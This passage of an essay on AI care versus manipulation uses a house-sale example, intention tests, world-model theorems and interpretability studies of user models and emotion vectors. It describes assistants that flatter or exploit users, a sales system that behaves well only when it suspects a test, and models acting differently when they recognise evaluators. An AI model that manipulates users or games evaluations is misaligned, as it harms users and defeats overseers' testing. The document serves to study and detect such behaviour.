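Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). A path-specific objective counts only the reward that reaches the system along permitted paths. The forbidden paths run through what they call delicate states, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate deliberately and hard to specify the right reward for. The designer calculates the reward as if the delicate state had developed the way it would under some default behaviour, as in the training that treated Maria's loneliness as fixed.

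In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives it a reward of 1. A short path would give it 10, but someone is standing in the way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the short path whatever it does, so pushing adds nothing to its calculated reward and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

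Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, because the agent responds to changed circumstances without having caused them. But although the agent won't push anyone into the river to get its ice cream, it also won't rescue anyone who falls in, which shows that avoiding manipulation is far from care.

Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't prevent it from harming them accidentally. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training, which removes that incentive, slowed the change in users' preferences compared with ordinary training but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The method is safe only when the delicate state, in this case users' preferences, can withstand unintended influence.

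### What would make the action pointless

An incentive concerns what would benefit a system, whereas an intention concerns why it acted as it did. Ward and colleagues propose a test for intention that resembles Batson's easy exit. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway.

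The test also distinguishes aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. When someone acts to bring about several outcomes that are only enough to motivate them together, we have to suppose that all of those outcomes are guaranteed.

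Ward and colleagues apply this to a recommender that receives a reward of 1 if a user watches something and 0 if she doesn't. The user likes either comedy or drama, and she will watch anything that suits her taste or is addictive. The recommender can therefore do equally well by serving her taste or by showing her addictive videos. Ward and colleagues call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative, but the recommender would have the same aim under both. If she were certain to watch anyway, it would have no reason to serve her taste, so serving her taste is only a means, as good advice was for the assistant that wanted Maria to renew her subscription.

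### Maria's offer in numbers

Suppose the buyer's offer for Maria's house is generous and expires at midnight, and she has wanted to move for a year. Selling would be worth 10 points more to her than keeping the house. An assistant can recommend signing tonight, tell her to follow her heart, or recommend waiting. Each reply has a probability that she signs and an approval score, the rating out of 10 she would give at the end of the conversation. Her expected welfare is the probability that she signs multiplied by what the sale is worth to her.

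The assistant then receives an appraisal showing that the offer is far too low. Selling would now leave Maria 10 points worse off instead of 10 points better off. Her chance of signing and her approval stay the same, because she doesn't know about the appraisal.

| Reply | Chance she signs | Approval | Welfare, generous offer | Welfare, low offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend signing tonight | 0.9 | 8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × −10 = −9 |
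| Tell her to follow her heart | 0.6 | 7 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × −10 = −6 |
| Recommend waiting | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 |

While the offer is generous, an assistant that aims at a sale, one that aims at Maria's approval and one that aims at her welfare all recommend signing, so nobody watching them that evening could tell them apart. After the appraisal, only the assistant that aims at her welfare changes its advice, which distinguishes its motive from the other two.

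To distinguish seeking the sale from seeking approval, suppose also that Maria resents being hurried. She is as likely to give in as before, but her approval of a recommendation to sign falls from 8 to 4. The assistant that seeks approval now tells her to follow her heart, which scores 7. The next table adds an assistant that follows the rule of always advising people to wait.

| What the assistant tracks | Generous offer | Low offer | Low offer, and she resents being hurried |
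|---|---|---|---|
| A sale | sign | sign | sign |
| Her approval | sign | sign | follow your heart |
| Her welfare | sign | wait | wait |
| The rule | wait | wait | wait |

No single column identifies all four motives. Under the low offer, the assistant that follows the rule behaves like the one that aims at Maria's welfare. They differ only under the generous offer, when the rule-following assistant would let her miss a good chance. Batson faces the same problem with principles. An observer can distinguish a student who helps Elaine out of duty from one who helps for her sake only in a case where duty and Elaine's good conflict.

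Ward and colleagues' test can reveal a further motive behind the sale. Suppose the company promises the closing system its commission whether or not Maria signs. If the system then stops recommending that she sign, its motive was the commission, and the sale was only a means. If it continues, its behaviour depended on the sale itself or something else that goes with it. Guaranteeing the commission is like letting the student go home, since both offer an easier way to satisfy a selfish motive.

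Real systems may have mixed motives. Suppose an assistant values a guaranteed sale at 10 points and each point of Maria's welfare at *w* points. Under the low offer, recommending signing scores 9 − 9*w* and recommending waiting scores 2 − 2*w*, so the assistant recommends signing whenever *w* is less than 1. An assistant that gives Maria's welfare nine tenths of the weight it gives the sale would offer the same advice as one that gives it none. A tester could distinguish them by making the sale more harmful. If selling reduced Maria's welfare by 40 points, the scores would be 9 − 36*w* and 2 − 8*w*, and any assistant with *w* above 0.25 would tell her to wait. The painful shocks in Batson's experiment similarly tested the strength of the students' concern for Elaine, but by making helping worse for the students until that outweighed their concern.

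### Why capable systems will have a model of her

The assistants in the table share the same estimates of how Maria will react. A mathematical result gives us reason to expect something similar of real systems if they are capable enough. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

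Researchers use "world model" in several senses. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can refer to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state. They show how to recover these probabilities by giving the agent goals and observing only its choices.

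The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a gentle question calms Maria with a probability of 0.35, and a researcher wants to know whether this number can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. The agent will ask her 20 gentle questions. Before it starts, it must bet that she will calm down either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet and wins about 58 per cent of the time. When *k* is 7, "at most 7" is better and wins about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that always picks the better bet therefore switches to "at most" when *k* reaches 7, and 7 divided by 20 is 0.35. To switch in the right place for every such choice, the agent must have learned, in some form, how often gentle questions calm her.

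Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. If an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on every goal with up to *n* steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that does at least 90 per cent as well as possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps. The longer the plans an agent can carry out, the more accurate its model must be. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states. This version recovered the probabilities well on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

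The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, that it never randomises, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. Most of these assumptions fail in Maria's case. She would be exasperated well before the twentieth gentle question, so the probabilities would change. She may also be unable to get her house back once she has sold it, so some states may not be reachable from others.

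*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe. The extension still requires goals that refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. "Maria is content" is such a goal, because an assistant sees only what she writes. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying environment.

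The theorem does not cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. An app that only reacts to a goodbye may therefore need to know very little about its user. But an assistant that could reliably bring about many different long-term outcomes involving Maria, such as a sale by spring or a happy move to a flat near her sister, would need to know how she responds to what it says.

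We should therefore expect both the helper and the manipulator to have an accurate model of Maria. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the agent has a model but doesn't show what the agent uses it for. A good enough model can in principle support any well-defined goal, so if an assistant's goal changed, it could use what it already knows about Maria against her.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model covers everything a carer would want to know. The model's relative error can be very large for rare events, so an agent can be highly capable without having learned about them. If there is a small chance that Maria would fall into despair after selling, a system could become excellent at closing sales without representing that risk.

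### Where behavioural tests fail

Changing one circumstance in a test may change more than the tester intended. Ward and colleagues got one sensible result when they tried their method on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. This suggests that the first answer was meant to get him medical help.

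In another test, the model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result implies that the model had been trying to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped when he already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already had the knowledge.

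Testers can also be wrong about what a system believes. If an assistant recommends signing after it receives the low appraisal, it may be indifferent to Maria's welfare, or it may have concluded that the appraisal is a forgery. The table excludes the second possibility by assuming that every assistant accepts the same facts. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of behaviour, goals and world model, in which a tester can work out the third from any two. A tester who has only the behaviour needs to check independently what the system believes, for example by asking it to estimate the value of the house when it has nothing to sell.

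The most serious difficulty is that a system may recognise a test. Batson hid the purpose of his experiments because people behave differently when they think someone is judging them. A system that wants sales can do the same if it has learned that testers withdraw systems that exploit people. Under the low offer, recommending signing instead of waiting raises its chance of a sale by 0.7. Suppose it would lose seven future sales if caught, and it assigns a probability *t* to Maria being a tester's invention. It gains from recommending signing only if 0.7(1 − *t*) is greater than 7*t*, so it behaves like the helping system once *t* is above about 9 per cent.

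Such a system is more dangerous than a student who helps Elaine because God is watching. The student believes God sees her everywhere, so she will behave just as well after the experimenters have gone home. The sales system behaves well only when it suspects a test, and it doesn't suspect one when it deals with Maria. A failed test is therefore usually better evidence about such a system than a passed one, because the system has a reason to fake good behaviour and little reason to fake bad behaviour.

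Testers can make their cases more realistic, or compare tests with records of ordinary use. Both help, but a system that is better at modelling people will probably be better at noticing when a person's messages seem fake. Researchers can also look inside the system for signs that it has recognised a test, if they know what to look for.

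## What has been found inside language models about their users

A motive to sell Maria's house and a motive to help her would both have to rely on some picture of her, so it makes sense to look for that picture first inside a language model. In 2024, Chen and colleagues looked for one in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Theirs was the chatbot that stopped mentioning direct flights to Hawaii once they had set its user's status to low. They trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. One set of probes used activations taken after the researchers had added an unfinished sentence about the user's age or education, and another used activations from the end of the user's own message. The first set was more accurate, but the second worked better for steering.

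A probe that reads age accurately is evidence only about predictive use, because it shows that the model has information it could use to predict what the user will say or want. The answer about Hawaii shows that such information can change what the model tells a user. Someone with little money may want to hear about the cheaper routes first, but she gains nothing from being told that direct flights don't exist. The model may have reproduced the way people in its training text talk to poorer customers, without any aim regarding this user.

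A model can also encode information about a user that has little effect on its behavior. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, encodes a user's age but is poor at acknowledging it or acting on it. Steering the model toward the user's real age group improved both. Finding Maria's age in this model with a probe would therefore be little help in predicting how the model would treat her.

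### Guesses from names, jobs and sports

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested what four open models infer about users who don't state their gender or income. They trained probes on 2,500 invented dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each dialogue also mentioned someone with different traits, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to read the user's traits and not any trait in the text. They then applied the same probes to messages that contained only a name, a job or a hobby.

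In Magistral, a French model, a gender probe ranked a typically male and a typically female first name in the right order about 99 per cent of the time. When users mentioned their jobs, the probe's gender reading in Qwen3, a Chinese model, had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States.

The models' advice showed a similar pattern. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male-sounding ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused more than 98 per cent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes listed sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job in a pair 82.7 per cent of the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not examine GPT-5's internals, so their evidence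 for that model is only behavioural.

These predictions come from group averages, like those of the early patient preference predictors, and the model bases its advice on them. The advice might suit many of the people who receive it. But if a woman asks for a sport and the model suggests zumba because of her first name, it has chosen the suggestion for women in general. If her name affected career advice in the same way, she might never learn which jobs the model had left out.

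Language models sometimes keep a stereotyped guess about a user after she corrects it, whereas a carer who guessed from appearances could accept the correction. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave models conversations full of stereotypical cues and found that, for a number of groups, the stereotyped inference persisted even after the user said she belonged to a different group. They largely corrected this by using a probe to steer the models' activations toward her stated identity. A model that fails in this way relies on its own guess about the user despite the better evidence she has given it. This can happen without any bad aim, but it would undermine a system that did aim at her good.

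Both studies used invented conversations, which may matter a good deal. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit statement about the user. The probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but on natural conversations they scored 0.43 for Llama 3.1 and about 0.4 for two other models. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 on them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the "right answer" in the natural conversations was the model's own answer when asked about the user. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a probe trained on "I am a widow" will detect how a model represents widowhood when the only clue is a remark about cooking for one.

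### The user as the model takes her to be

How a system treats Maria depends on what it assumes about her, even when it is wrong. If it assumes she is a property investor, it will answer her as one. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore set out to find what a model assumes about its user, whether or not it is true. They call this the model's revealed belief and identify it from later answers. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate, a model that answers in euros is treating her as someone who uses the euro.

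Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to read such beliefs from a language model's activations. The decoder is a copy of the model that receives these activations together with a question in plain English, such as what the original model thinks the user's nationality is. They trained it on examples in which the original model's behaviour had already revealed the answer, then tested it on real conversations from people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. For the smaller of two Llama models, the decoder named the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73 per cent of the time.

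The difference between 61 and 73 is what we would hope to see from an instrument that measures the model rather than the person. But it comes from one trait in one model, because the researchers found no suitable follow-up questions for the other traits or for the larger model. In the larger model, direct questions about gender scored 26 per cent when open and 6 per cent when multiple choice, well below the decoder's 47 per cent. Asking a system what it has inferred about Maria may become less informative as systems improve.

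Reading a belief was again easier than changing it. A decoder connected to a single middle layer could often read a belief, but when the researchers used it to alter the belief, only the decoder's output changed, and the model's behavior stayed the same. Steering the model reliably required a decoder connected to every layer.

Holmov and colleagues built a method for both reading and changing what a model represents about its user. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The method compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and adds them to the activations of a second copy, which has never seen the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. In Llama 3.1, editing these numbers changed the model's answer about the user 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary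 steering and 13 per cent for random changes of the same size. Answers about other traits, which the researchers hadn't meant to alter, changed 37 per cent of the time. The researchers also found that changing the intent a model attributed to its user changed how often it refused a request.

Some of this spillover may come from how models organize what they register about a user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sorts a model's picture of its user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. It reports that each occupies a small region with several dimensions, and that the four don't reduce to one general "user" direction. A single number for how well a system "understands" Maria would therefore leave out most of its picture of her, since the system could represent her grief in detail but her knowledge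 of house prices badly.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher or a member of certain AI organisations. For example, they can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects vary between models and individuals. They complicate the tests with Maria's offer, because the people who run such tests are often ones a model could recognise.

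Choi and colleagues suggest that what a model does with its picture of a user is probably legitimate if the user would endorse it when fully informed. The closing system would fail this test, since Maria would hardly endorse its plan to speak last if she knew the reason. This is a useful rule of thumb, and it shares an idea with the account of manipulation as hidden influence. It also has that account's weakness, since the pharmacist who liked hearing that his theft was a temporary loan might have endorsed that reply even with all the facts in front of him.

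### Guesses about what the user wants

A carer needs to know much more about a person than their age and gender. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what models assume a user is looking for. They asked models to describe the person behind each message. The messages included 500 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. All 500 posters were in the wrong, including one who asked about ignoring reserved parking signs at supermarkets. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions of people who wanted personal advice. It appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's descriptions for the forum posts.

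A model's description of its own assumptions might have nothing to do with how it produces answers. To test this, Cheng and colleagues had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or that the user is right. They trained probes to predict these scores from the models' internal activity, then used the probes to steer the models. Weakening some of the assumptions made the replies less flattering, which is good evidence that the internal patterns affect the answers. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made the replies more flattering.

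The training text may partly explain this. Cheng and colleagues found that people who ask an AI a question want objective information more often than people who ask another person the same question. A model trained on conversations between people would therefore offer comfort too often. In Noddings's terms, it infers a need for reassurance that the user hasn't expressed. Someone who sincerely wants to help can make the same mistake.

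But the same steering result would follow if the model aimed only at approval. A flatterer who came to think that Maria wanted frankness would be frank to please her. Changing the model's picture of the user would change its answers whether it aimed to help or to flatter, so the result doesn't show which aim the model has.

Better information about users doesn't reliably stop models from flattering them either. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. With access to these conversations, four of five models became more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a short profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. When explaining politics, the models echoed the user's views more only if they could infer those views accurately, so flattery evidently doesn't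 always come from misunderstanding the user.

All these studies show that models hold information about their users and that this information sometimes changes the models' answers. None tested whether a model answers as it does for the user's sake or someone else's. Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to addressing this because it looks at the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's.

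### How Anthropic made 171 emotion vectors

Anthropic's researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write stories of roughly one paragraph in which a character feels one of them. Claude wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop, so "loving" had 1,200 stories. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said, thought or physically felt.

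The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. For example, if there were only two activations, and they averaged 5 and 3 for the loving stories and 4 and 1 across emotions, the vector for "loving" would be 1 and 2. The researchers then removed patterns that also varied across emotionally neutral conversations. The closer a model's activations lie to the direction of the vector, the stronger the reading for that emotion.

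Such patterns help a language model predict text even before anyone trains it to be an assistant, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Anthropic concludes that the model largely acquires these representations while learning to predict text, and that later training changes when they become active.

The readings can reflect danger that the user hasn't noticed, not just the user's mood. In one version of the test with rising doses of Tylenol, the user says that he feels great and would like help getting more, yet the reading for "terrified" still rises with the dose. A carer also needs to notice such danger, since someone who received only this man's feelings would be pleased for him.

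### Two speakers

A model in a conversation has to keep the user's emotions separate from those it is about to express. To find out how, Anthropic's researchers generated dialogues in which a person and an assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They used these dialogues to make separate vectors for the person's emotion and the assistant's emotion, with different vectors for the person's turns and the assistant's turns.

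The model has one set of representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. The two sets are nearly perpendicular, so a strong reading on one implies almost nothing about the other. The researchers found the same arrangement when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. While writing to Maria, Claude can therefore represent both her sadness and the warmth of its reply, and keep the two separate.

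Noddings's carer also has another person's feelings alongside her own, but this separation is not enough to show care, since a novelist needs it to write a quarrel and a swindler needs it to stay calm while his victim panics. More suggestively, the vectors for the other speaker seem to include something of how the present speaker might react. They may be partly descriptive and partly directive, like the hen's food call. If so, a pattern that registers Maria's sadness would also make some response to it more likely, and whether that response was for her sake would depend on what training had attached to it.

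The readings are also local, following the emotion that matters for the next few words. The researchers found no pattern that tracks one person's emotional state throughout a conversation. A probe could therefore find no sign of Maria's grief at one moment and a strong sign a sentence later. That wouldn't mean the model had forgotten her grief, since it can look back at what she wrote earlier whenever it needs to.

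### "Loving" and "angry"

Anthropic reports that when a user writes that everything is terrible right now, the "loving" vector becomes active before Claude starts its reply and stays active during it. The initial activation therefore can't be caused by kind words in the reply. The researchers also found that, for eight other messages, readings taken just before the reply began predicted its emotional tone better than readings taken at the end of the user's message, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59 respectively.

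However, those eight messages suggest that "loving" may reflect the assistant's general manner more than any particular person's need. The reading rose before the reply to someone who had lost a job after fifteen years, but also before the replies to a user who had a dull sales report to write and to one who had just learned that honey never spoils. Noddings took conduct that varies with the person as a sign of care. A rise in all three cases doesn't provide that sign, though the amount of the rise could still differ. Still, the warmth didn't prevent Claude from speaking plainly. It told a user who had put all his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a colleague's advice that it was concerned about the decision.

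Another example is closer to manipulative use. A user asks how to maximise engagement among a mobile game's lower-income players aged 18 to 29 who spend heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" vector is active throughout Claude's private reasoning, in which Claude notes that the features would exploit gambling tendencies in people who can less afford the losses. Claude refuses, and the vector's activation falls as Claude asks whether it can help with something else.

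The reading doesn't establish that Claude was angry on the players' behalf. The "angry" vector was also active when the model refused other harmful requests during training, so it may accompany refusal in general. A system that followed a rule against exploiting gamblers could produce the same reading as one that wanted those players to keep their money. The researchers found the example among the transcripts with the strongest readings, out of more than 6,000, so it is a good illustration but doesn't show how often this happens. Their steering experiments on misbehaviour dealt with blackmail, cheating on programming tests and flattery. None removed the "angry" vector to see whether Claude would then help the game's owner.

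The researchers did use steering to study what the model prefers to do. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Judging by these ratings, Claude strongly prefers not to do what the system closing Maria's sale does. But steering with the pattern for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303, even though the activity still helped or harmed the same people.

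### When warmth turns into flattery

Anthropic's most important result for the difference between warmth and care is that adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic in conversations that invite flattery. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but also harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative.

In one conversation, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested the user was remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses. It proposed painting something specific, dating it and sealing it with a witness, and said the fear was worth talking to someone about. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at a tenth of the activations' average size, Claude told the user to paint with intention instead of fearing the gift, and asked what they would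 love to paint next, with a yellow heart. When the researchers subtracted the same amount, Claude listed the likely errors of memory more bluntly and didn't mention the fear.

This user's comfort and good conflict, much as Maria's approval and welfare do after the low appraisal. Someone who believes that painting a disaster may foretell it needs to learn, with some kindness, that it doesn't. The "loving" vector represents a warmth that also produces flattery, which is not yet concern for the user's good. If the vector represented such concern, adding more of it should have made Claude try harder to free the user from the fear, perhaps with a gentler version of the sealed painting. Instead, Claude dropped the test from its reply and endorsed the delusion.

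One could object that steering is crude, because adding a pattern at every step may push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Affection produced by a drug is similarly poor evidence about ordinary love. The vector also comes from stories about loving characters, many of whom are indulgent. A devoted mother who follows Noddings's advice to see people in the best possible light can miss her son's relapse, even though her love is real. These objections are fair, and they suggest that the vector captures how affection sounds, which both a good friend and a flatterer need to convey.

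Unsteered conversations suggest the same thing. When a user said that his late grandfather was communicating with him by flickering the lights, the "loving" reading was high while Claude acknowledged that this comforted him. It fell while Claude explained how readily brains find patterns, although for a caring friend, giving that explanation would be part of being kind.

The clearest evidence that warmth does not determine whether a reply helps the user comes from comparing Claude before and after its training as an assistant. In one example, a user says that she has stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens, and asks it not to tell her to spend less time with it. The "loving" and "empathetic" readings were high in both versions. The earlier version said that it was honoured by her trust and offered to help her feel understood by others while keeping their "special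 connection". The later version told her directly that cutting off her family was a warning sign, and its readings were higher for "weary" and "gloomy" and lower for "elated". The later reply looks much more like beneficial use, but the "loving" reading alone would not have distinguished it from the earlier one.

Anthropic suggests training models toward the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who disagrees honestly and warmly. That would be a real improvement for the painter, but it would still be a manner, and among the most useful ones for a system whose goal was to get Maria's signature.

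### Steering empathy

If warmth is too broad a target, researchers might try to strengthen a more specific part of empathy. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied three parts that earlier researchers had distinguished in online peer support: acknowledging the person's emotion, interpreting her situation, and asking questions that invite her to say more. For each part, they took 100 replies that had it and 100 that lacked it, and subtracted the average activations for the second group from the average for the first. They then added the resulting vectors to three small open models as the models answered posts from people seeking support.

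Each vector increased the part it was meant to increase, but often reduced another. In Llama 3.1, the vector for questions raised the questioning score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for acknowledging emotion by 0.225. The trade-off was weaker in the other two models. This may be partly because, in a short reply, a question takes the place of a word of sympathy. A carer also has to choose between the two, but does so by looking at the person, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount of questioning for everyone. In Noddings's example, a mother comforts her baby before she investigates, but someone whose house is on fire would rather have the questions first.

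Automated raters supplied all the scores, and Ha and colleagues say that claims about how much empathy people perceive would require human judges. The study also didn't address whether the replies did anyone any good. The researchers left out posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm, because models tend to answer those with standard safety messages, so the results don't cover some of the people to whom a reply matters most. The raters saw only text, so if an assistant asked Maria what frightened her most about living alone, the question could earn the same score whether the assistant was trying to help her decide or, like the franchisees with their manual, trying to find the pain.

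## Whether internals could tell the three uses apart

A probe for loneliness can't distinguish an assistant that wants to help Maria from one that wants her signature, so researchers would have to change something inside each system and see whether its advice shifts. Four proposed experiments could do this in principle, but existing research covers only parts of them.

### Changing approval and welfare separately

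Suppose researchers have found one pattern that tracks how much Maria will like a reply and another that tracks how well off the reply will leave her. They show the system the generous offer, where recommending that she sign tonight scores 8 for approval and 9 for welfare. They steer the represented approval down to 4 and use a probe to check that the represented welfare is still 9. Then they restore the represented approval and steer the represented welfare down to −9.

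A manipulative system that plays on Maria's weak points to earn her praise would stop recommending the sale if its represented approval were lowered, but not if its represented welfare were lowered. The helping system would stop only if the represented welfare were lowered. A system that only forecasts gives no advice, but lowering the represented approval would change its prediction of Maria's rating, and lowering the represented welfare would change its prediction of how she will be living in the spring.

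The behavioural version of this experiment needed a low appraisal, which a system might recognise as fake. Steering leaves the conversation unchanged, so it needs no fake appraisal. But the result could mislead if steering changes more than the researchers intend, as Holmov and colleagues' edits to a user model did. If lowering the predicted approval also lowered the predicted welfare, the helping system would change its advice and look like a flatterer. The change might be justified, because a client's dislike of advice can be a sign that it is bad for her.

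### Following a weakness to the reply

Maria's tendency to agree with the last speaker could affect a reply because the system predicts that exploiting this tendency would harm her, or because it predicts that she will comply. To find out which, researchers could run the system with and without this fact in its notes. They could then use activation patching, which means repeating the run that includes the fact but replacing one internal pattern, such as the assessment of harm, with its value from the run without the fact.

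Suppose the closing system arranges to speak last in 80 per cent of runs when it has the fact and in 30 per cent when it doesn't. If patching its forecast of compliance lowers the rate from 80 to 35 per cent, then 45 of the 50 points, or nine tenths of the effect, pass through that forecast. Patching its assessment of harm should make little difference. In the helping system, patching the assessment of harm should remove most of its caution about giving its own view first. In the forecasting system, the fact should raise the predicted chance of a signature only through the forecast of compliance.

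However, a helper also needs to forecast compliance. It holds back its opinion because it expects Maria to adopt it. The path may run from the weakness to compliance, then to harm, then to the reply. If so, patching either the compliance pattern or the harm pattern would remove the caution. A closing system might also assess harm if harmed clients tend to sue. So researchers would have to check what each pattern leads to, not just whether it lies on the path. They might also find neither pattern on the path, because training could link a weakness directly to a reply, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to target users by their favourite colour.

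### Looking for replies chosen by their effect

A system might write whatever its training has made likely, or it might compare several possible replies and choose one for the reaction it would produce in the person. Researchers could look at the activations just before a reply begins for signs of more than one candidate reply, each with a predicted reaction. If they found such signs, they could alter the predicted reaction to one candidate and see whether the system then wrote a different reply.

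The closing system might be choosing between two remarks, one about the roof and one about Maria's late husband. If researchers made it represent the remark about her husband as more likely to get a signature, it would make that remark. The helping system would switch remarks only if the change affected how well it expected Maria to decide. If researchers made the same kind of change in a forecasting system that predicts which of two letters Maria would answer, only its prediction would change. This evidence would be directly relevant to Klenk's account of manipulation, because it could reveal a system that gives sound arguments only when they are the most effective option.

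Finding no such comparison wouldn't rule out manipulation, because the selection may have happened during training. A model that learned from users' ratings can flatter people without predicting anyone's reaction. Finding one wouldn't prove manipulation either, since a doctor with bad news also chooses her words by how the patient will take them. Researchers would need to know which feature of the predicted reaction decides the choice.

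### Reversing the incentive

Suppose the company has been paying the assistant a commission on each sale. Researchers tell the assistant that it will now receive the commission only if Maria keeps her house. Over many conversations, some about good offers and some about bad ones, they record the assistant's internal readings for the payoff, Maria's approval and her welfare, and check which of the three its advice follows.

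If the closing system was aiming for the commission, it will now argue against even a generous offer. The helping system will still base its advice on Maria's welfare. The forecasting system's predictions will stay the same, as long as the new payment doesn't affect what anyone says to Maria.

In the behavioural version, an assistant that doesn't change its advice may not have believed the announcement. Researchers can rule that out if the readings show that its represented payoff has reversed. But a system that has come to want the sale itself will ignore the reversal just as the helper does, so the bad offers are essential to tell them apart. A system that suspects a test may also behave well until the test is over.

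### Turning activations into text

All four experiments depend on finding the right patterns, and a recent method can suggest where to look. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of a model. The first writes a short explanation of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the first copy for explanations that lead to more accurate reconstructions. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

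Researchers can also edit an explanation and reconstruct an activation from each version. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gives them a direction for steering. They replace the original activation h with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the push relative to the size of h.

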